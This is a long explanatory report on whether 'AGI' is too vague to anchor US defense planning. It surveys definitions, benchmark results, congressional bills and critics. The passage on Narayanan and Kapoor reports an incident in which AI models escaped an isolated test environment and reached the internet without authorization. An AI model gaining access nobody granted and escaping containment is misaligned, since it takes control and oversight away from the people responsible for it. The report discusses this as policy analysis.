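# The argument that AGI is too ill-defined to anchor national security planning

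## What does AGI mean, and how did it enter security planning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks count, which humans set the standard and how to test whether an AI meets it. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AGI, and since about 2023 American defense analysts and legislators have debated how to prepare for it. Some defense scholars and policy analysts think the term has no operational meaning, so no threat assessment, budget or trigger for action should depend on it. They prefer capability-specific planning, which focuses on named abilities and the harm each makes possible. Examples of these abilities are attacking computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and operating for long periods without supervision.

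### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one job or a small family of jobs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a level very few people reach and does nothing else. A general system would adapt by itself if its task or setting changed. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a slight change before it works well again.

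Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, blurred this contrast, because a single model can draft a letter, write code and answer questions about chemistry. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 matched a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but did only about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better, at most other tasks, including mathematics. Researchers often call such a profile "jagged". A plainer term is uneven capabilities, meaning that one AI system is above expert level at some tasks and below novice level at others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later models, which were strong in tasks that draw on knowledge but had critical deficits in long-term memory.

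Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in most or all cognitive domains. METR, a group that tests AI systems, writes in its short overview *AGI* that AGI could lead to superintelligence, especially if AI systems take over research on AI and robotics. When AI systems do a large share of the work of building better AI systems, it is called automated AI research.

Military writers do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, defines both as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant domain. Since September 2026, the US administration has added to the confusion by calling all AI "Super Intelligence".

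### Where the definitions came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland presented as a poster at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns machines that could copy themselves and assemble products molecule by molecule, and the arms race they might start. Gubrud argued that advanced AI could produce much the same dangers without nanotechnology.

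Gubrud used AGI to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and apply general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in almost any part of "industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs ranging from running a mine or a factory to piloting an aircraft, analyzing intelligence or planning a battle. He reasoned that people limit how fast a country can arm and fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A military and its factories could run without those limits once machines did the thinking.

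Computer scientists got the term separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The paper also credits Gubrud with the first use, though it quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military". Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

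OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition has the advantage of relying on something economists already measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price. They add that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job for years after it becomes able to, so AGI could arrive without showing up in economic data.

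The charter also contains an early attempt to use AGI as a trigger. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's definition of AGI has varied, however. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on AGI altogether, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

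Google DeepMind's researchers took a different approach and replaced the single finishing line with a scale. Morris and colleagues rate a system on generality, meaning how wide a range of non-physical tasks it covers, and on performance, meaning how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system earns a rating by reaching the required performance on most tasks:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
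|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Other definitions of AGI lie far apart on this scale. Morris and colleagues place most older ones, including Legg's, at the competent level, and OpenAI's charter at the exceptional level. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system at the 80th percentile and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Google DeepMind's own safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is about systems at the exceptional level.

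The scale does not yet provide a working test either. According to the paper that introduced it, classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard set of benchmark tasks, which the paper leaves to future work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to settle claims that AGI has arrived, also concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

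### How the term reached planners

RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government on defense, started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say the initiative's central question is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI, which they describe as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. They do not claim to know when AGI will come, and they call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". They argue for planning anyway because a government that assumed AGI away would have no ideas ready if it arrived. The initiative has since become a permanent center. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center has run hundreds of simulations for officials and executives, and it aims to get past "definitional disagreements" to practical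 consequences.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI first among the 32 recommendations in its annual report. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

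The commission defined its goal in one sentence that sets two different standards. AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that equaled people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, which describes something close to superintelligence. A program manager awarding multiyear contracts would need to know which machine to buy. The wording also varied at publication. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the report as saying that AGI would "usurp", rather than "surpass", the sharpest human minds.

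In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND argued for AGI planning before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described problems ranging from sudden "wonder weapons" to instability between rival powers, and urged the Pentagon to consider them in its next National Defense Strategy. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Because this scenario specifies an ability, a skill level and a quantity, an official could prepare for the announcement without deciding whether the model counts as AGI.

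Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) conceded that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and loosely described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He also told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing that it was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman's description included no test for whether AGI has been reached, and without one nobody can check his forecast. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* criticized the hearing for shedding little light on what AGI is. The term still kept spreading. In September 2025 RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,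 a collection by security scholars (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and Congress has since written AGI into defense legislation.

### What a plan needs from a concept

A vague term does little harm in a speech, but a plan needs one precise enough to trigger an action, guide spending, direct intelligence collection, and let someone check afterwards whether the plan worked.

A hypothetical case from ordinary defense work meets all four. Suppose a country's main naval base lies 900 kilometers from a hostile neighbor whose longest-range missile flies 600. The government decides that if the neighbor tests a missile able to carry a half-ton warhead 900 kilometers, it will move interceptor batteries to the base. The test flight triggers the move without a debate over whether the neighbor has become a "major missile power". Budget staff can price the batteries and radars in advance. Intelligence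 analysts know to look for larger engines and longer test flights. Years later, an auditor can compare the radar tracks with the deployment orders to check whether the government acted on time.

The half-ton warhead matters because the same missile flies farther with a lighter load, so "range" means little without a stated load. Once the government has fixed the load, the distance and the tracking method, it has an operational definition, which specifies the observation or test used to decide whether something is present.

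Defense organizations use such rules every day, and witnesses at the March 2025 hearing mentioned two (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). Dan Tadross of Scale AI described shipboard defenses that act on "very clear triggers" because an incoming missile leaves people no time to decide. David Ferris of Cohere, another AI company, cited the $250,000 limit below which a contracting officer can buy without a competition.

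The equivalent for AI is a capability threshold, a stated level of a specific ability that triggers an agreed response. For example, a government might commit to warning power grid operators when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

An indicator is an observable sign that a threshold is near or that a system has crossed it. The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation on AGI names no indicators. Another recommendation on the same list asks for a classified assessment of how well American intelligence can monitor signs that China is preparing for imminent conflict, such as its rate of crude oil stockpiling and shifts in production from civilian to military industry.

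Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do. Mitre told the senators that new models arrive with "no user manual" and that benchmarks are therefore crucial, particularly for cyber operations and for help with biological weapons. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Tadross warned that models score abnormally high on published benchmarks because they have already seen the questions, and said that his company writes new ones for defense customers.

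Critics make two claims against using AGI as a planning concept. The first is that the term is ambiguous, which an agency could in principle fix by choosing one definition and keeping to it. The second is that AGI doesn't correspond to any real threshold, because AI abilities improve unevenly and the dangerous ones arrive at different times. If the second claim is right, even a precise definition would set an arbitrary threshold.

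## Why do critics say the term has no operational meaning?

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked whether the company was formally announcing that it had reached AGI, he answered that the word had become more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (*GPT-6 Is Already This Strong, So Why Do We Still Refuse to Call It AGI?*, 2026). Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted.

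In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was telling interviewers that the term was not useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes this reversal. Critics often repeat his phrase "not a super useful term", which Asia Times quotes along with his reason, that definitions vary so widely. The remark carries some weight because OpenAI exists to build AGI, but it is also convenient for Altman, who had forecast AGI within a presidential term.

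Critics have turned this unease into several separate arguments, and a planner can accept one while rejecting another.

### Ambiguity

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, defends past use of the term but rejects its present use. In a 2026 essay, she compares AGI to a cloud because it looks like a single thing from a distance but is a spread of many related ideas up close. In the early 2000s, nobody could build anything like a general system, so the details of the definition made no practical difference. The term was clear enough to tell a listener that you didn't mean a spam filter or a program that reads zip codes.

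The differences between definitions of AGI might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly, the way a child moves from preschool to a doctorate, because one system would have satisfied every definition at about the same time. But AI's capabilities are uneven, so a system can satisfy one definition years before another. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. One listener now takes "AGI" to mean a chatbot that can use tools, while another takes it to mean AI that could run civilization without people.

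She objects that the term now misleads people who think they agree. She doesn't object to vagueness itself, since love and justice are vague too. Whether a vague concept can still guide a plan is a separate dispute. She advises anyone who expects a sudden change to name the development that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. If people must have a single word for much more capable AI, she would accept "superintelligence", because today's systems are still well outside the range of things it could mean. But the US administration habitually calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the word no longer works for anyone writing to Washington.

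An agency that picked one definition would avoid this confusion among its own staff. But its plan would still have to pass through Congress, contractors and allied governments, which each define the term differently. Even a single body can be inconsistent, as the US-China commission was when it used two incompatible standards in one sentence. Picking a definition is also harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on which one the agency picks.

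### Five definitions and the systems of late 2026

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford set the loosest standard. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* summarizes their 2023 essay, which said AGI had already arrived because large language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The leading systems of late 2026 meet that standard, as did their predecessors three years earlier.

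François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, tests something close to this with its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the system has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, infer the goal and plan a route to it.

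Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was with the standard setup, so it should be compared with 62.7 percent. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. Huxiu adds that Astra invents useful notation while solving a problem and then discards it, so nothing carries over to the next task. Whether Astra meets Chollet's definition depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the system and whether a skill counts as acquired if the system promptly loses it.

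OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The closest available measure is the Remote Labor Index. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often evaluators found the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for Astra.

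Even after that sharp rise, the best system falls short on nearly three projects in five. The index also sets an easier standard than the charter, because it counts a tie as a success and includes no projects that require someone to be physically present. So AGI has not arrived by the charter's definition.

*A Definition of AGI*, one of several schemes for scoring progress toward AGI, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains taken from research on human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and the systems of late 2026 would surely score higher. Judging by Astra's discarded notation, they probably still have a deficit in long-term memory, whereas an educated adult who solved a hard problem would remember the next day how it was done.

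Other definitions are based on economic effects rather than on the machine itself. METR lists one from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who defines true AGI as world economic growth of 10 percent a year. The world economy grows at about a third of that rate, so there is no sign yet of AGI in Nadella's sense.

| Definition | Evidence on the leading systems of late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
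| Does open-ended tasks without direct training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Large language models did this by 2023 | Met |
| Efficiently acquires new skills (Chollet) | 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the setup |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index | Not met, but the gap is closing fast |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten domains (*A Definition of AGI*) | Strong on knowledge, weak on lasting memory | Probably not met |
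| Raises world growth to 10 percent a year (Nadella) | Growth is about a third of that | Not met |

The table pools results from several systems, so it shows more ability than any one of them has demonstrated. The AGI Society warns against treating abilities spread across different models as the abilities of one.

The unevenness is starker when mathematics is included. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society reports, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation and which specialists had worked on for years, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*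 (2026). Meanwhile, an AI left to run a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved its staff's leave requests without scrutiny and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu.

A second Huxiu article, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?", 2026), explains that Astra approaches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but often fails when the procedure is long and the goal is vague. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work.

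Reliability is another complication, and few definitions of AGI mention it. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can independently complete 12-hour tasks at a 50 percent success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80 percent. A hacker who can try again after each failure may accept the lower rate, but an officer who wants to hand over air defense would find even 80 percent far too low. The same system could therefore be a serious threat and still be useless for work that demands reliability. A single verdict on whether it is AGI would hide this from both the people defending against it and the people thinking of buying it.

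Huxiu instead concludes from the disagreement that AGI can't be here yet, arguing that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold. This assumes that people recognize AGI on sight. Toner concludes from much the same disagreement that they don't. Her reading fits the table better, because people who agreed on every score in it could still argue indefinitely about the last column.

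### No threshold worth acting on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think even an agreed definition would give planners nothing to act on. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay on their site AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone could observe that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, because the bomb exploded, and this immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability is decisive and AI changes an economy only as businesses reorganize around it, which took decades with electricity and computing. So if a company declared that it had built AGI, governments and businesses would have no reason to do anything differently.

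Critics also argue that definitions of AGI never settle because people care about its expected effects on the world but have to define it by properties of a machine, which are only loosely linked to those effects. A definition based on effects, like the charter's, can't be tested in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society shouldn't allow. Some researchers instead ask whether a system truly understands cause and effect. Nobody can observe that directly, and machines have passed indirect tests such as the Turing test without the humanlike understanding that people hoped the test would detect. Most definitions therefore rely on benchmark scores, which encourages developers to build systems that beat benchmarks.

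Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that they can do so even then. According to Huxiu's second article, he expects AI's effects to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point afterwards.

The argument applies to the US-China commission's proposal for a program to race to AGI. A program with no observable goal has no clear stopping point, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody could say how much more money it would need.

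Forrester, a research and advisory firm, takes nearly the opposite view in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It found that Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. It told clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model", and said this should change what their next planning meeting is about. Relabeling Astra did not change what it could do, though the new label may well get executives' attention. Any sensible change of plan would have to be based on Astra's abilities, which clients could have read about without the label.

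For defense planners, the weaker part of the essay is its reliance on slow adoption. A whole economy may need decades to absorb a technology, but a single intelligence service can use a new way of breaking into networks as soon as it has one. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they do not analyze military AI, so their timetable for the economy cannot be assumed to apply to war or espionage.

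Their treatment of control is also dated. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do, and they argue that people can withhold power however capable AI becomes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet without authorization. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan describe it as the first publicly known incident of its kind in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot*, a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The models used their capabilities to gain access that nobody had decided to grant. But officials could respond to the incident without settling whether the models were AGI, so it doesn't revive AGI as a planning concept.

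Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a threshold in AI development could matter a great deal. AI systems might learn to improve themselves at an accelerating rate, which could bring sudden changes in AI's impact, and the two want governments to have early warning of it. But they say definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because a system could qualify as AGI while far from improving itself, or the other way round.

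### Contradictory predictions

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025) focuses less on the definitions than on the stories people build on them. Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, takes his main example from Henry Kissinger's last book, written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. The book predicts that AI will determine world order and also destabilize everyone. It says leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with very little uncertainty. It also predicts that humanity will either lose control of a race among many powers or live under one unchecked victor.

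Lindsay compares this to the principle of explosion in logic, by which a contradiction proves anything. Suppose a statement P and its denial are both true. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. An official could replace Q with "build it first" or "ban it everywhere", and the same contradictory story would support either policy.

The comparison overreaches logically. The book's warning about destabilization applies only if states leave AI unmanaged, and the passage about losing control or living under a victor describes two possible outcomes, as any forecast made under uncertainty might. But a more modest version of the point holds. If a story about AGI fits order and chaos equally well, no later event can count against it, and nobody can check afterwards whether a plan based on it was right.

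Lindsay also argues that such stories survive because AI companies, defense contractors and acquisition offices can use them to sell products or policies, whether the stories promise paradise or warn of a Chinese victory. This is a reason to examine the claims closely, but it isn't evidence that they are false. People with a stake in older weapons programs also have reasons to downplay AI.

Lindsay opens his essay by complaining that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", but his own forecast depends on which one he uses. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He assumes that AGI means one system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is among the most demanding definitions in use. Under the definition used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, the probability was already 100 percent when he wrote. Neither number helps a reader judge whether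 to worry about AI-assisted attacks in 2030.

### Is "general" a coherent idea?

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), Milton Mueller, also at Georgia Tech, disputes that generality is a coherent property for a machine to have. In the subtitle, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts digital governance. If he is right, a better test won't help, because there is nothing for it to detect.

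Jan Krikke also argues in Asia Times that talk of AGI assumes that intelligence is one capability, that a single system can reproduce it and that the result would resemble human thought. He compares AI and human intelligence to an airplane and a bird, which both fly, but by entirely different means. In his view, human intelligence grows out of bodies, cultures and experience that software doesn't have.

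The airplane is an awkward comparison for Krikke's purpose. Air forces plan around the range, speed and payload of aircraft, and it has never mattered to them that aircraft don't flap their wings. Likewise, using statistical methods doesn't stop an AI from finding flaws in software. The comparison is a good reason not to expect AI to have the same strengths and weaknesses as humans, but it doesn't show that a machine can't be general.

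Agüera y Arcas answers Mueller more directly by separating generality from performance, as Google DeepMind's scale does. In his interview with Musser, he says that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting the next word in any text requires grammar and much knowledge of the world. Once a model can do that, he says, people can ask it for an open-ended range of things. This gives "general" a reasonably clear meaning, although not everyone accepts it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, while today's models need most of the internet.

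If Agüera y Arcas is right, the concept is coherent but doesn't help planners much, because generality arrived around 2023 and they can't use it as a warning of anything still to come. That leaves the level of performance, but Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

### Irrelevance to policy

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan never mentioned AGI, and CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the omission. The commentary calls AGI an arbitrary term that may matter to industry insiders but has no bearing on how a country should develop and use AI. It argues that the debate lacks careful, evidence-based thinking about how to deploy existing systems.

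In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), the security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn observe that politicians describe AI as a race even though researchers can't agree where the finish line is, which makes any policy of reaching it first "inherently dubious". They cite a September 2024 hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal said in a single sentence that AGI was both "here and now" and one to three years away. They also recall that in 2002 the director of MIT's AI laboratory joked that the true definition of AI was "almost implemented".

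The Action Plan is decent evidence that a government can write an AI strategy without using the term AGI, but weaker evidence that the idea had no influence. Horowitz and Kahn note that the plan emphasized the most advanced AI, more infrastructure and a race for dominance, and they quote Time magazine's judgment that it would grant many wishes of companies certain that AGI was near. Dropping the term can leave an assumption about AGI in place and make it harder to challenge.

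Horowitz and Kahn also stop short of CNAS's conclusion. They write that officials should not abandon thinking about AGI, and that many good policies for adopting today's AI would also hasten more advanced systems. They object to spending on a race at the expense of near-term use. The lack of a finish line only partly supports that objection, because a government that can't know when it has won could still be harmed by being behind.

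### If progress is very fast

Much of this criticism dates from 2025, when GPT-5 seemed to many people like an ordinary improvement. Horowitz and Kahn listed shallow reasoning among the persistent limits of large language models. About a year later, AI was solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which raises the question of which arguments depend on progress being slow.

Two of the arguments clearly depend on the pace of AI progress. Horowitz and Kahn describe competition with China as a marathon, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a lead of a few months means little in a contest lasting decades. If AI systems took over most AI research, a few months might cover several generations of models, and the trailing country could face abilities it had no time to prepare for. Lindsay's forecast of approximately zero would also be in doubt, but his complaint about stories that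 fit every outcome would still hold because it doesn't depend on pace.

Toner's argument holds better for immediate decisions than for long-term planning. By her own account, differences between definitions matter only if systems satisfy them at widely different times, and rapid progress brings those times closer together. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. If AI met most of the remaining definitions within two or three years, an official deciding whether to train more network defenders for 2032 could ignore the differences. They would still matter to an official deciding whether to restrict a particular model this month, and fast progress would leave less time to debate them.

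Of the critics' arguments, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can recognize AGI only afterwards holds up best. Brockman came close to conceding it in September 2026, when he said that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. A government whose plan took effect when AGI arrived would have needed to know at the time that it had arrived.

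## What happened when laws, contracts and agencies relied on the term?

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that defined AGI. Congress put most of the bill into the annual defense act that December, keeping the term but dropping the definition. Comparing the two texts is therefore a fair way to test the critics' argument.

### The definition in the Rounds bill

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee would have forecast AI's path toward AGI, assessed adversaries' progress, and written a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt AGI. The strategy would have included measurable goals and possibly loans or purchase commitments to fund adoption. The committee would also have developed "counter-artificial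 general intelligence strategies" against hostile use.

The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and distinguished them from narrow systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains. A Pentagon official applying this definition in late 2026 would have to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies.

The words "with the potential" are the hardest to apply. The official would need to know whether "potential" refers to how a model performs as sold, how it performs with good add-ons, or what a later version might do. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on whether it ran with an adapter. On the broadest reading, no test could show that a large language model lacks the potential.

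"Match or exceed" sets a minimum but no maximum. A program that equals people and one that far surpasses them would both be AGI, although the Pentagon would be unlikely to want the same strategy for each. The definition also doesn't specify whose intelligence counts as "human intelligence". Google DeepMind's scale places the median skilled adult two levels below the top 1 percent.

Whether a system can do "most cognitive tasks" depends on how someone draws up the list. Suppose an evaluator lists ten tasks and a system matches people on four of them, including mathematics. That is less than half, so the system isn't AGI by this definition. A colleague then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and the system passes all four. The same system now matches people on seven of 13 tasks, which is most of them.

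Officials could confidently apply only one part, the exclusion of narrow systems. It rules out a program that only recognizes ships in satellite photographs. But chatbots were already too general to count as narrow in 2023, so the exclusion doesn't help the official with Astra.

These defects would have mattered less than the critics might expect, because nothing in the bill depended on AGI arriving. The committee had to exist by April 1, 2026, report by January 31, 2027 and close at the end of 2027, regardless of what AI could do by then. A loose definition is tolerable in a law that commissions a study, but it would have done more damage to the adoption strategy, because a buyer can't set measurable goals for acquiring something nobody can identify.

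### The law Congress passed

The revised version became Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which differs from the bill in several ways:

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
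|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Matches or exceeds humans on most cognitive tasks, at least potentially | None |
| Assessment of adversaries | Their path toward achieving AGI | Their use of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Adoption strategy | For AGI | For "advanced or general purpose" AI |
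| Money | May include loans, guarantees and purchase commitments | Broad resource requirements |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI, but the law's list of definitions does not include the term. The list does include AI, using an older definition, and "innovation ecosystem", a phrase that helps determine who may join the committee.

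Other wording in the law raises the same difficulty. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. If "existing" refers to the day the law took effect, the policy should cover Astra. If it refers to the day the committee meets, the policy can only cover systems that don't exist yet.

Readers have filled the gap in different ways. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* cites IBM's description of AGI as matching or exceeding human abilities "across any task", a much higher standard than "most cognitive tasks". In *The NDAA*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) summarize the law's duties. The law asks for a strategy on "advanced or general purpose" AI, which they describe as "advanced AI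 and AGI". If "general purpose" means adaptable to many uses, the strategy should cover chatbots the Pentagon already has, but if it means AGI, the strategy concerns machines that may not exist.

There is a case for leaving the definition out, because standards in a statute can become outdated quickly and are hard to change, as Basumallik and colleagues observe about another part of the same act. The committee is free to adopt its own definition and revise it. But Congress will then have trouble judging the committee's report, because a report that treats AGI as a distant possibility and one that treats it as already here could both satisfy Section 1535. An auditor would have no basis in the law for preferring either.

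That other part, Section 1533, also shows that a precise definition can leave out systems it should cover. It requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold is easy to check, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users and so escape assessment.

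As of June 30, 2026, the authors had found no public sign that the Pentagon had formed the steering committee or held a meeting, although the deadline had passed three months earlier. The law doesn't require the department to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it hasn't acted. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The authors worry that its senior members will delegate the work and produce a report that does no more than satisfy Congress. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, suggesting that it focus on competition with China.

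The report is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. That part will be the first required product that will let outsiders see whether the committee chose a definition.

AGI seems to be less prominent in the next defense bill. The House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027 cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement, AI agents, AI incident reporting and adversaries' AI capabilities. Basumallik and colleagues, who reviewed the drafts in July, mention no provision on AGI. An assessment of China's progress toward AGI would fit under adversaries' capabilities, but they describe that subject in terms of AI generally.

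### The OpenAI–Microsoft contract

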